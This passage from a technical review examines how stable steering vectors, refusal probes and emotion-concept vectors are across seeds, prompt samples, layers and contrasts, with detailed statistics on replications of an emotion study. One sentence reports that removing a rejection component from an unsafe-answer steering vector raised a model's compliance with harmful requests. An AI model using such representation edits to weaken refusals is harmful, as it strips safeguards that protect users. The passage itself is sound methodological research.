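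The effect of steering hardly changed between the two seeds. The toxicity score fell by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.011 between seeds, and the sycophancy score fell by 0.073, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The choice of test prompts probably matters more, because the toxicity effect had a standard deviation of about 0.20 between prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.028 for 50 target prompts.

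A second comparison in the same paper shows less agreement. It measured two random resplits of the prompts against the circuit from the paper's own split. The average cosines were only 0.827 for toxicity and 0.767 for sycophancy, and the edge overlaps were 0.429 and 0.224. These are apparently the same two runs as before, because the steering effects match to the third decimal. If so, the reruns resembled each other more than either resembled the original. Both reruns drew from fixed pools of prompts and may have shared many of them, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how much the published vectors depend on their examples.

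In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) group the activations of harmful prompts into clusters by tracking which points join up as a distance threshold grows. They subtract the mean of the nearest harmless prompts from each cluster's mean and average the results into one vector. They then measure how much better this vector separates held-out harmful and harmless prompts than an ordinary difference of means. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five seeds gave gains between 0.0075 and 0.0127, with a mean of 0.0092 and a standard deviation of 0.0022, or 24 per cent of the mean.

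The unchanged sign is weaker evidence than it seems. Guérand and Nguyen tested candidate settings on several seeds and discarded those with a small average gain, so settings with gains near zero were unlikely to be kept. The five reported runs come from that stage. The "best" gain in their main results, 0.0127, is the highest of the five seeds and is 38 per cent above the mean. It is more than one standard deviation from the mean, although they write that all five seeds are within one. The seeds also didn't change the data split, so the 24 per cent excludes any variation that a different set of prompts would add.

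The spread over seeds can be a poor guide to how other recipes will perform. In their comparison of six models, the best gain for the same Llama model at any layer from 8 to 20 was only 0.001, which is below the 95 per cent interval for the mean over the five seeds (0.0065 to 0.0119). The sweep included layer 15, which the tuned method uses, so the difference probably comes from other settings. All these gains are tiny partly because the measure has a ceiling. It divides the gap between the class means by the standard deviation of both classes combined, so it can't exceed 2 when the classes are equally large, and the ordinary vector already scored 1.97.

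Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, split a difference-of-means vector into component concepts. They match each activation from the positive texts with a similar one from the negative texts, subtract, and train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. In a vector meant to represent unsafe answers, they found directions for hacking, explosives and disinformation, but also for rejecting the request.

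A difference of means weights a vector's components by how often they occur in the examples, so a new sample with more questions about hacking would shift the vector towards hacking. That shift could also change how the steered model behaves. When Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a rejection component from the unsafe vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the steered model's score on a benchmark of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.057 to 0.352.

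### Refusal probes that differ between seeds

Probes trained as classifiers can differ far more between seeds than these vectors do. In an online forum discussion, a researcher reported that refusal probes trained with different seeds had distinct directions, with lower cosine similarities than expected. The researcher attributed this mainly to the original dataset, which had only about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity, so the probes might have overfitted or become stuck in different local minima.

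If the probes were logistic, too little data is the more plausible explanation, because the loss of a logistic probe has no separate local minima. A small dataset can also leave the probes different when training starts from random weights and has no penalty on large ones. Each step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training activations, so training on 120 examples can change them in at most 120 dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the part of the random starting weights in the other 3,976 never changes. This part doesn't affect the scores of the training texts, so the probes from every seed can classify those texts perfectly while their vectors stay different. A penalty on large weights would shrink this part towards zero.

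Different directions can also do equally well on new texts. Suppose that activations vary equally in all directions within each class and that the class means are eight standard deviations apart. A probe at 45 degrees to the ideal direction still separates the means by 5.7 standard deviations and classifies 99.8 per cent of texts correctly. Two such probes with unrelated errors have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but a test on a few hundred texts could hardly distinguish them from each other or from the ideal probe. Correlation with human ratings is more sensitive to these errors. If the best possible correlation were 0.80, each probe would reach only about 0.57.

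Accuracy on the training texts is even weaker evidence. In Braun's less steerable datasets, the two classes overlapped along the difference of means but separated almost completely along the directions found by two fitted classifiers. Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations and plotted the same 1,000. Because there were far fewer activations than the 4,096 dimensions, a classifier could separate the classes cleanly whether or not the model represents the behaviour.

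### Estimating a spread from two or five runs

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is very uncertain. If results are roughly normally distributed across runs, the chi-squared distribution gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one.

| Independent runs | Range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 times the observed value |
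| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.4 times |

The observed spread in CircuitSteer's toxicity effect is 0.011, but with only two runs the true spread could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.35. The upper end is twice the effect itself, so it is not a useful limit. For Topological Steering, the true spread could be anywhere from 14 to 68 per cent of the mean gain, even ignoring the selection of settings.

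All five results were positive, but that alone is compatible with a recipe that gives a negative result in up to 45 per cent of runs. The sizes of the gains suggest a lower rate, because their mean is 4.2 observed standard deviations above zero. But if the true standard deviation were at the top of its range, the mean would be only 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and about 7 per cent of runs would give a negative result.

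If two runs of an extraction recipe produce vectors with a cosine of 0.5, the recipe does not always find the same direction. A close match between two runs is much weaker evidence that the recipe is stable, because it may be luck.

With only two runs, the cosine between their vectors is sometimes more informative than the standard deviation of their effects. When the error is spread over hundreds of directions, the cosine in effect averages over them and is nearly the same for every pair of runs. It varies more when the vector has only a few parts. In one toxicity test on Gemma-2-2B, CircuitSteer with 30 edges used 33 features, about eight in each of four layers. If the features are equally long and roughly perpendicular, replacing one of the eight in a layer lowers the cosine there from 1 to 0.88.

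## The valence correlation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in Gemma 2 27B

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, from calm to excited. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for these two scales in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model made by their employer, Anthropic. A replication on an open model followed in September 2026, and an October study of six related models measured how much the correlations depend on the sample of stories.

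### 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write one-paragraph stories about characters who felt each emotion, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. With 100 topics and 12 stories per topic for each emotion, this design gives 205,200 stories. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the mean over its 1,200 stories minus the mean over all the emotions.

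They then cleaned the vectors. They ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the principal components $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that together explained half of the variance in those activations. From each emotion vector $v_e$ they removed the part lying along these components:

$$v_e^{\text{clean}} = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k \cdot v_e)\,p_k$$

In a PCA of the 171 cleaned vectors, the first component explained about 27 per cent of the variance and the second about 14 per cent. An emotion's score on a component is the projection of its vector onto that component. In 1977, James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published human ratings of valence and arousal for 45 of the 171 words. Across those 45 words, scores on the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and scores on the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues were not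 surprised by this and treated it as a sanity check on the vectors.

In the earlier examples, one vector scored many texts. Here each of the 45 items is a concept vector with its own sampling error, and the axis that scores them comes from all 171 vectors. Extracting the vectors from new stories would therefore change both the items and the axis.

### The replication in Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the same method to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The base version has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The replication kept the 171 words, the story prompt, the averaging from the 50th token, the difference of means, the 50 per cent threshold for the clean-up and the 45 rated words. Hollowell had to decide how to do other steps because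 the original study had not specified them or had not released the material.

| Step | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Not released | 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Neutral transcripts | Not released | 500 new dialogues from the original prompt |
| Layer | About two thirds of the way through | Layer 31 of 46 |
| Signs of the components | No rule stated | Set by lists of anchor emotions |
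| Words used to fit the components | Not fully specified | All 171, then scores for the 45 rated words |

Hollowell reports not tuning any of these decisions on the Gemma results. An earlier version of the analysis fitted the components on the 45 rated words alone, which greatly affects the arousal results. To check the stories, Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion.

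The first component explained 26.7 per cent of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.72. The second explained 13.4 per cent and correlated with arousal at 0.67. Each component was nearly uncorrelated with the other rating (−0.13 and −0.02). In 5,000 random reassignments of the ratings to the words, neither correlation reached its observed value, so both are very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

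### What the interval around 0.72 measures

Hollowell estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by resampling the existing one. Each of 10,000 rounds drew 45 words with replacement from the 45 rated words, so some words repeated and about 16 were left out. The resulting 95 per cent intervals for the correlation were 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. The valence interval nearly matches the Fisher interval calculated earlier for the same correlation and number of words.

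All 10,000 rounds used the same stories, emotion vectors and components, so the intervals measure item sampling error and not run-to-run spread.

The original valence correlation of 0.81 lies inside the replication's interval. Comparing the two correlations directly also gives little evidence of a difference. They differ by 0.22 on Fisher's scale, and the standard error of the difference between two independent correlations over 45 items each is $\sqrt{2/42} = 0.22$. If the true correlations were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 31 per cent of the time.

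That calculation treats the two sets of words as separate samples, but they are the same 45 words with the same ratings. An unusual word tends to raise or lower both correlations together, so their difference is less uncertain than the calculation implies. The size of this effect depends on how closely the two models' scores for the words agree. A standard test for correlations that share a variable would put the gap at 1.6 standard errors if the scores correlated at 0.80. If they correlated at 0.95, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. The original study shows Claude's scores in a plot but doesn't publish the values, so Hollowell could not run this test.

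Comparing models on the same words can greatly reduce the standard errors. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared arousal correlations between Gemma models by drawing the same random words for each model. The standard errors were only 22 to 27 per cent of those from the formula for independent samples. The valence correlations of 0.72 and 0.81 are indistinguishable on the published evidence, but a paired comparison on the same 45 words might distinguish them if Claude's scores were available.

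### Resampling the stories

The October study covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 in three sizes, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned versions have had further training to follow instructions. All six models processed the same 205,200 stories from the replication. When Hollowell extracted the vectors for the 27B base model again, they matched the earlier ones to within about a billionth, as expected since the stories were the same.

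To estimate how much a different sample of stories would change the results, Hollowell bootstrapped the stories. In each of 1,000 rounds, Hollowell drew 1,200 stories with replacement from each emotion's 1,200, then recomputed the vectors and correlations. The components removed in the clean-up stayed fixed. The values after the ± signs are standard deviations over the rounds.

| Gemma 2 model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
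|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.711 ± 0.003 | 0.499 ± 0.021 |
| 2B tuned | 0.764 ± 0.003 | 0.363 ± 0.023 |
| 9B base | 0.715 ± 0.003 | 0.577 ± 0.009 |
| 9B tuned | 0.777 ± 0.003 | 0.554 ± 0.011 |
| 27B base | 0.720 ± 0.003 | 0.668 ± 0.010 |
| 27B tuned | 0.772 ± 0.003 | 0.578 ± 0.021 |

This is the closest available measurement of run-to-run spread for these correlations. For valence in the 27B base model, the standard deviation over stories is 0.003, and the interval from resampling words corresponds to one of about 0.08. The choice of words therefore contributes more than 25 times as much uncertainty as the sample of stories for valence, and about 8 times as much for arousal.

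The spread is small partly because each vector averages 1,200 stories. If the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stories, it should be about 0.010 for the valence correlation with 100 stories per emotion, and about 0.03 with 12.

Resampling old stories only approximates generating new ones. Claude writes several stories on one topic in each reply, and stories from the same reply may resemble each other. In the extreme case, all 12 stories for a topic would share the same error, and the 1,200 stories would carry no more information than 100. The true standard deviation would then be $\sqrt{12}$ times the bootstrap value, or about 0.010 for valence and 0.035 for arousal in the 27B base model. However, the bootstrap also tends to overestimate the standard deviation because it lets some topics appear more often than others by chance, whereas a new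 run with the same design would again have exactly 12 stories per topic.

The bootstrap also doesn't account for variation from sampling the neutral dialogues used in the clean-up. Omitting the clean-up lowers the valence correlation in the 27B base model from 0.720 to 0.681. A new set of 500 dialogues would probably change the correlation by much less, but neither study measured this.

Hollowell also re-extracted vectors from the 27B base model with two seeds at a few layers, apparently using random subsets of the stories. At the last layer, the similarity matrices from the two extractions correlated at only 0.895. The square-root relation given earlier for two independent runs implies that each would correlate at about 0.946 with the matrix from an unlimited sample. The same relation gave 0.985 at layer 31, which implies that two extractions there correlated at about 0.97. The run-to-run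 spread measured at one layer may therefore understate the spread at another.

### Possible reasons for the gap of 0.09

Using new stories of the same kind is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.81 and 0.72. The gap is nine times as large as even the pessimistic standard deviation of 0.010. This comparison assumes that Claude's correlation is about as stable as Gemma's, which is plausible because Sofroniew and colleagues used the same number of stories.

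Instruction tuning may account for part of the gap, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a tuned model and the replication used a base model. The valence correlation was higher in the tuned version of Gemma at every size, by 0.052 to 0.062. At 27B, tuning raised it from 0.720 to 0.772, which would account for more than half of the gap if Claude's training had a similar effect. Hollowell doesn't draw this conclusion and uses the Claude values only as reference points.

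The evidence for the tuning effect depends on the test and the set of ratings. Hollowell preregistered a minimum difference of 0.15 and a significance test that treats the correlations as independent. The average increase of 0.056 met neither criterion, with a p-value of 0.32. An unregistered bootstrap that drew the same words for every model gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.030 to 0.091 for the increase. With a larger set of ratings, which covers 161 of the emotions, the increase was almost the same, at 0.058, but the test that assumes independence gave a p-value of 0.036.

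Changing the layer can also change the correlation more than using a new sample of stories does. In the 27B base model, the correlation was 0.720 at layer 31 and peaked at 0.749 at layer 34. Hollowell suggests another possible reason, based on the original study's plot. Claude's most pleasant emotions appear to form a separate group at one end of the first component, while Gemma's pleasant emotions form a continuous cloud. A separate group can raise the Pearson correlation even if the component doesn't rank the words by valence any more accurately. The Spearman correlations would help test this explanation.

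### Why the arousal correlation is less dependable

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, even though the replication's correlation of 0.67 is almost identical to the original 0.66, because the correlation depends on which emotions the PCA includes. When the PCA uses only the 45 rated words, arousal no longer lines up with the second component. With random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal failed to line up with the second component in two out of three cases. The median correlation fell to 0.43, with the middle half of the subsets between 0.19 and 0.65.

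The arousal axis is still present in these cases. Hollowell refitted the components on the 45 words in all six Gemma models and found arousal on the third component each time, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. PCA orders components by variance, and with 45 words the second and third have almost the same variance, so a small change in the data can swap or mix them. When Hollowell resampled the 45 words, arousal appeared on the second component in 25 to 36 per cent of draws, depending on the model.

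Even with all 171 emotions, the second and third components of the 27B base model explain similar shares of the variance, 13.4 and 11.6 per cent. Noise can therefore mix these two components, but it can hardly rotate the first, which explains twice as much variance as the second. This probably explains why resampling the stories changes the arousal correlation three to eight times as much as the valence correlation.

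The multiple correlation shows how much information about arousal the two components hold together. It is the highest correlation that any weighted sum of the two scores can reach. If the two sets of scores are uncorrelated over the 45 words, then

$$R^2 = r_2^2 + r_3^2$$

where $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the correlations of arousal with the second and third components. Across the six models $R$ stays between 0.725 and 0.750, while $r_2$ ranges from 0.363 to 0.668. For the 27B base model, $R = 0.746$ and $r_2 = 0.668$ give an $r_3$ of about 0.33. If the two components also had equal variance, rotating the second by 10 degrees towards or away from the third would change its correlation with arousal to 0.72 or 0.60. A researcher who reported $R$ would get a steadier number than one who reported the second component alone, though a fit with two predictors has more freedom to match chance patterns in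 45 words.

The arousal correlation also depends on the layer. In the 27B base model, the component's correlation with arousal was −0.41 at layer 26, 0.67 at layer 31 and 0.74 at layer 38, with the component's sign held fixed across layers. The 2B models have 26 layers, and Hollowell rounded two thirds of that, 17.33, to layer 17. In the 2B base model, the arousal correlation was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18, a difference of 0.157, which is more than seven times the standard deviation over stories. Using layer 18 also removes nearly all of the apparent effect of model size. The 27B base model's arousal correlation is 0.168 higher than the 2B base model's at layer 17, but only 0.012 higher than the 2B base model's at layer 18.

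### Clusters that change with the seed

Sofroniew and colleagues also sorted the 171 vectors into ten clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts from randomly chosen centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The random seed sets the starting centres, so it can change the final clusters, but it does not change the emotion vectors or their correlations with human ratings.

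The adjusted Rand index measures how well two clusterings agree. It counts the pairs of items that both clusterings put together and corrects for the number expected by chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{N_{12} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(N_1 + N_2) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of possible pairs, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second clusterings each put in the same cluster, and $N_{12}$ is the number that both put in the same cluster. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

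Hollowell repeated the clustering with 50 seeds, keeping the best of ten random starts for each seed. The mean agreement between pairs of seeds, corrected for chance, was 0.686, and the lowest was 0.467. The published clustering puts 1,730 of the 14,535 possible pairs of items together. A second clustering with the same cluster sizes would share about 206 of those 1,730 pairs by chance, and about 1,250, or 72 per cent, if the agreement were 0.686. Without the correction for chance, the agreement would be 93 per cent, because most pairs are apart in both clusterings.

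The published clusters came from seed 0 and had an agreement of 0.547 with the original study's clusters. The average over the 50 seeds was 0.660. Fixing the seed made the result reproducible, but using seed 0 understated the match. Seed 0 was also less typical than most seeds, and its mean agreement with the others was 0.622.

Gemma's clusters match Claude's almost as closely (0.660 on average) as they match each other across seeds (0.686), so most of the apparent disagreement between the models could come from k-means. Claude's original clusters also come from only one seed, and another seed might have matched Gemma's better or worse.

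Some clusters hardly depend on the seed. The joy, anger and fear clusters matched the original ones best, while words such as "infatuated", "bored" and "embarrassed" often changed cluster. The cosine similarities between the vectors don't involve clustering, so they show more reliably which emotions are close. For example, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987.

Variation between seeds can change whether two models are judged to differ. For the October study, Hollowell set a minimum agreement of 0.51, below which two models' clusters would count as reorganised. This threshold was two standard deviations below the mean of a run of 20 seeds on the 27B base model. A later run of 20 seeds on the same model had a mean of 0.695 and a standard deviation of 0.077, which would have put the threshold at 0.54. The clusters of the 2B and 27B base models agreed at 0.53, which is above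 the original threshold but below the later one. Hollowell kept the registered threshold and disclosed the discrepancy.

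## Changing the corpus, the layer or the contrast

When Hollowell resampled the stories but kept the recipe fixed, the valence correlation changed by about 0.003. Other researchers have repeated parts of the emotion study on open models with different stories, layers or contrasts, and some of these choices changed a correlation by more than 0.5.

### Two models, two corpora and every layer

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*. They extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from two instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers). They had each model write a corpus of 1,539 stories, nine per emotion, then ran both corpora through each model. At almost every layer, they ran a PCA over the emotion vectors and correlated the first component with human valence ratings from a large lexicon.

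The highest correlation at any layer was 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma, close to the original study's 0.81. The models reached these peaks at very different depths.

| Model and layer | Apertus's stories | Gemma's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, layer 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Apertus, layer 20 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Apertus, layer 21 (two thirds of the way) | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Apertus, layer 23 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
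| Apertus, layer 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, layer 12 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Gemma, layer 13 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemma, layer 16 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, layer 17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gemma, layer 28 (two thirds of the way) | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Whether Gemma or Apertus seems to represent valence better depends on the rule for choosing the layer. Gemma scores higher when each model's peak is reported. At the layer two thirds of the way through, which the original study used, Apertus gets 0.57 to 0.69 and Gemma gets almost nothing. Comparing the peaks with Claude's 0.81 therefore favors the open models, because Claude's value comes from a single layer about two thirds of the way through.

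The effect of the corpus also depends on the layer. The peak correlations differ by only 0.04 between the two corpora in each model, but the difference reaches 0.41 at layer 20 of Apertus and 0.71 at layer 12 of Gemma. The correlation rises steeply with depth around both layers, and the rise starts earlier with one corpus than with the other.

A layer may still contain information about valence when the correlation is low. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the arrangement of the emotion vectors between all pairs of Gemma's layers and found a similarity of at least 0.73, where 1 means identical. They conclude that Gemma keeps the information after layer 16. The valence axis may simply have moved from the first component to a later one, as the arousal axis moved from the second in some of Hollowell's analyses. A multiple correlation of valence with the first few components would test this.

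The near-zero values in Apertus's early layers may have a similar cause. The correlations for the two corpora are 0.17 and 0.37 at layer 1, drop to 0.02 and 0.09 at layer 2, and barely change over the next eight layers. A single layer is unlikely to erase valence, since Hollowell obtained 0.48 in Gemma 2 27B from the input embeddings alone. More probably, one large component unrelated to valence dominates these layers.

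The first token could produce such a component, because in many transformers its activation is far larger than any other token's. Van der Ben and colleagues apparently averaged over all the tokens of a story, so the first token's weight in the average would be one divided by the story's length. The first component would then rank emotions by the length of their stories. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this by averaging from the 50th token on. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it could be tested with their released code.

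Dejan AI's company blog post *Do All Large Language Models Have Emotions?* reports no collapse in Gemma 4 31B, a larger model of the same family. The first component reportedly separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions at all 11 layers examined, from 8 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. The post gives no correlation with human ratings, and its model size, stories and precision (4 bits) all differ from those of van der Ben and colleagues. The result is at most a reason not to assume that every Gemma 4 model loses the valence axis halfway through.

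### One corpus from each author

The choice of corpus seems to matter more for arousal. With Apertus's stories, the correlation of the second component with arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model. With Gemma's stories, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories contain more cues to arousal. They point out that both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the gap isn't due to each model doing better with its own stories.

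However, both models read the same stories, so an unlucky draw of stories would lower the correlation in both. Each author model supplied only one corpus, with nine stories per emotion, so chance could have a large effect. Hollowell's standard deviations for arousal were 0.009 to 0.023 with 1,200 stories per emotion. If they scale with the inverse square root of the number of stories, they would be about 0.10 to 0.27 with nine. This extrapolation to other models and ratings is crude, but it suggests that a gap of 0.2 could come from the draw alone. A second corpus from each author model would show how much of the gap is due to the author model.

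The stories also differ in length, averaging about 215 words for Apertus and 144 for Gemma. Nine stories can cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so different emotions must have different topics, and part of each vector reflects those topics. The original design avoids this by giving every emotion all 100 topics.

Apertus and Gemma differ in architecture, training data and later training, so we can't tell from this comparison why their profiles over depth differ. The comparison does show that the layer two thirds of the way through isn't equivalent in every model.

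### Why the best of many layers looks too good

Some of a peak over layers is luck. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.70 at each of five layers, that a researcher measures it over 45 items, and that the errors at the five layers are independent. On Fisher's scale, 0.70 becomes 0.867 and the standard error is 0.154. The largest of five independent normal draws lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best value is

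$$0.867 + 1.16 \times 0.154 = 1.046$$

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78. The researcher would report 0.78 although no layer is better than 0.70.

Real layers are far from independent, because they process the same texts, the researcher scores the same items at each, and each layer passes on most of what it receives. If the errors at any two layers correlate at $\rho$, the excess on Fisher's scale is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The expected best value is then 0.72 for $\rho = 0.95$ and 0.71 for $\rho = 0.99$. In Gemma 2 27B, the similarity matrices at layers 27 to 34 match that of layer 31 at 0.999, so picking the best layer in this range gains little from chance.

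The peak of 0.76 in Apertus is a similar case. With Gemma's stories, the correlation stays between 0.748 and 0.761 from layer 23 to layer 31, and the peak is only 0.005 above the average of these layers. Reporting that peak is a problem mainly because it hides a real difference between early and late layers.

Two studies have measured how much accuracy rises when the layer is chosen on the test data. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to read properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from 12 layers of 16 language models. They split the words into three groups and, for each group, chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the other two. Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy on the test words themselves raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Each task had 800 examples, so the sampling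 error was much smaller than it would be with 45.

A larger effect appears in models of brain recordings, which Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) examined in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. Their selection penalty is

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat s}^{\text{test}}$$

where $M_s^{\text{test}}$ is the test score at layer $s$ and $\hat s$ is the layer with the best score on separate validation data. The penalty averaged 0.034 over 36 cases and reached 0.191 in one. In 9 of the 36, choosing the layer on validation data reversed the finding about whether an inner layer beats the output layer. The penalty can't be negative, and it also grows when the validation data lead to a poor choice, so it overstates the luck in the peak.

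A researcher can avoid the bias by fixing the layer beforehand or by choosing it on other data. A layer fixed by depth alone can miss the concept, as it would in Gemma-4-E4B, so choosing on other data is safer for a new model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by cross-validation on only the training texts, taking the earliest layer that best separates the two classes.

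For the emotion study, a researcher could choose the layer using words outside the original comparison, then report the correlation on the 45 words in it. The larger set of ratings that Hollowell used covers 161 of the 171 words, so at least 116 rated words would be available for choosing the layer. Near-synonyms across the two sets would leave them somewhat dependent, but far less so than if the same words were used for both steps.

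### A steering correlation with the opposite sign

Correlations that involve steering depend on further choices, including which items the researcher steers. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the emotion study on Llama 3.1 8B, with 171 emotions, 205,200 new stories and layer 21 of 32. Hong asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, in eight categories from helpful to unsafe, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which rise when an activity wins a comparison.

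The correlations that involve no steering closely matched the original. Across the 64 activities, the score along the vector for "hostile" correlated with the ratings at −0.71 in Llama, compared with −0.74 in Claude. Hong then added each of 35 emotion vectors to the activations on half of the activities and measured the average change in their ratings. In Claude, emotions whose scores correlated with higher ratings also tended to raise the ratings when added, with a correlation of 0.85. In Llama this relationship was reversed, with a correlation of −0.96.

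Hong attributes the reversal to the model, arguing that a positive emotion raises the ratings of helpful and engaging activities but lowers those of aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones so much that the average falls. An earlier, smaller run with the same model and code had just four categories, one of them negative, and its correlation of 0.87 had the expected sign. The emotion vectors from the two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.95.

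A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a positive emotion adds 8 points to each pleasant or neutral activity and subtracts 20 from each negative one. If a quarter of the activities are negative, as in the earlier run with categories of equal size, the average change is $0.75 \times 8 - 0.25 \times 20 = +1$. In the later run, three eighths of the steered activities were negative, so the average change is $0.625 \times 8 - 0.375 \times 20 = -2.5$. If the other emotions have the same effects in proportion to how positive they are, the correlation between an emotion's positivity and its average effect changes from +1 to −1, even though the model and vectors are the same.

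A correlation of −0.96 can therefore occur alongside a tiny average effect. Adding the vector for "content" lowered the average rating by 4.6 points in Llama, whereas adding "blissful" raised it by 212 in Claude. Hong attributes the difference in size to Llama's narrower range of ratings, about 690 points compared with 2,500. That accounts for a factor of 3.6, but the effects differ by a factor of 46. Gains and losses that cancel in the average could explain much of the rest.

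Hong's explanation is plausible but unproven. The earlier run also used only 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, so the activities weren't the only change. Claude showed the expected sign with all eight categories, so the activities alone can't explain the difference between the models. The two studies also used different stories and neutral texts, and Hong had to guess details missing from the original study, such as how to split the activities and whether to steer at one layer or several. Rerunning the four original categories with the new vectors would isolate the effect of the activities. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the vectors track Llama's preferences about as well as Claude's, and that the sign of an average steering effect can depend on what the researcher averages over.

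### Neutral text or other emotions as the contrast

The choice of contrast can also change a correlation a great deal, though the evidence comes from a weak source. *Grounded self-interpretation of functional emotional states in LLMs*, an unreviewed project summary on a forum, scored 60 texts by the cosine similarity between Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's last-token activation and an emotion vector. The scores' correlation with the texts' intended valence was −0.05 when the vectors were computed as emotional minus neutral text, and 0.51 when they were computed as one emotion minus the others.

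Item sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the two correlations. Their Fisher intervals for 60 items, −0.30 to 0.21 and 0.29 to 0.68, don't overlap, even without accounting for the fact that both correlations use the same texts.

The likely mechanism is a component that all emotional texts share. Write the mean activation for an emotion as $\mu_e = \mu_0 + g + s_e$, where $\mu_0$ is the neutral mean, $g$ is what the emotional texts have in common and $s_e$ is specific to the emotion. The two contrasts give

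$$\mu_e - \mu_0 = g + s_e, \qquad \mu_e - \bar\mu_{\text{others}} = s_e - \bar s_{\text{others}}$$

so the second contrast removes $g$. If $g$ is large, the neutral contrast yields vectors that mostly measure how emotional a text is, or how much its style resembles that of the extraction texts.

For example, let the first coordinate be the shared part and the second be valence, with happy texts at (3, 1) and sad texts at (3, −1) relative to neutral. The two neutral-contrast vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although the emotions are opposites. When projected onto the happy vector, a mildly emotional happy text at (1, 1) scores 1.3, less than the 2.5 for an intensely sad text at (3, −1). Contrasting happy texts directly with sad texts gives the vector (0, 2), along which the happy text scores 1 and the sad text −1.

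Subtracting the mean of the other emotions gives a vector in the same direction as the standard recipe, which subtracts the mean over all the emotions. With $N$ emotions, $\mu_e - \bar\mu_{\text{others}}$ equals $\tfrac{N}{N-1}(\mu_e - \bar\mu)$, where $\bar\mu$ is the mean over all of them. The vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues point in this direction before their clean-up. The choice between the two contrasts doesn't affect a PCA over the emotion vectors, because PCA subtracts their mean, but it does matter when a researcher scores texts with individual vectors, as in this project.

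The model stayed the same in this comparison, and the summary mentions no change other than the contrast. However, it presents the neutral contrast as an early version that failed, and it doesn't make clear whether results on the same 60 texts led to the switch. If they did, 0.51 is biased upwards, as is the score of a layer chosen because it scored best. The summary also attributes the original 0.81 to a model with 70 billion parameters, although Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact figures therefore deserve little trust, but the algebra holds for any model. A researcher can check for this problem by computing the cosine similarity between the vectors for two opposite emotions. If it is strongly positive, the vectors share a component that has little to do with the difference between the emotions.

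## Changing the numerical precision of the model

Researchers usually run open language models with 16 bits per weight. A large model may not fit into a graphics processor's memory at that precision, so many researchers round the weights to 8 or 4 bits. This rounding, called quantisation, is part of the extraction procedure. Rounding the same weights in the same way always produces the same model, so the rounding errors are the same in every run.

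### How rounding changes the activations

*When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) describes a common 8-bit scheme (INT8). The weights that feed one output share a step size $s$, which is the largest absolute weight among them divided by 127. The software stores each weight $w$ as a whole number of steps $q$ and later multiplies back to get $\hat w$:

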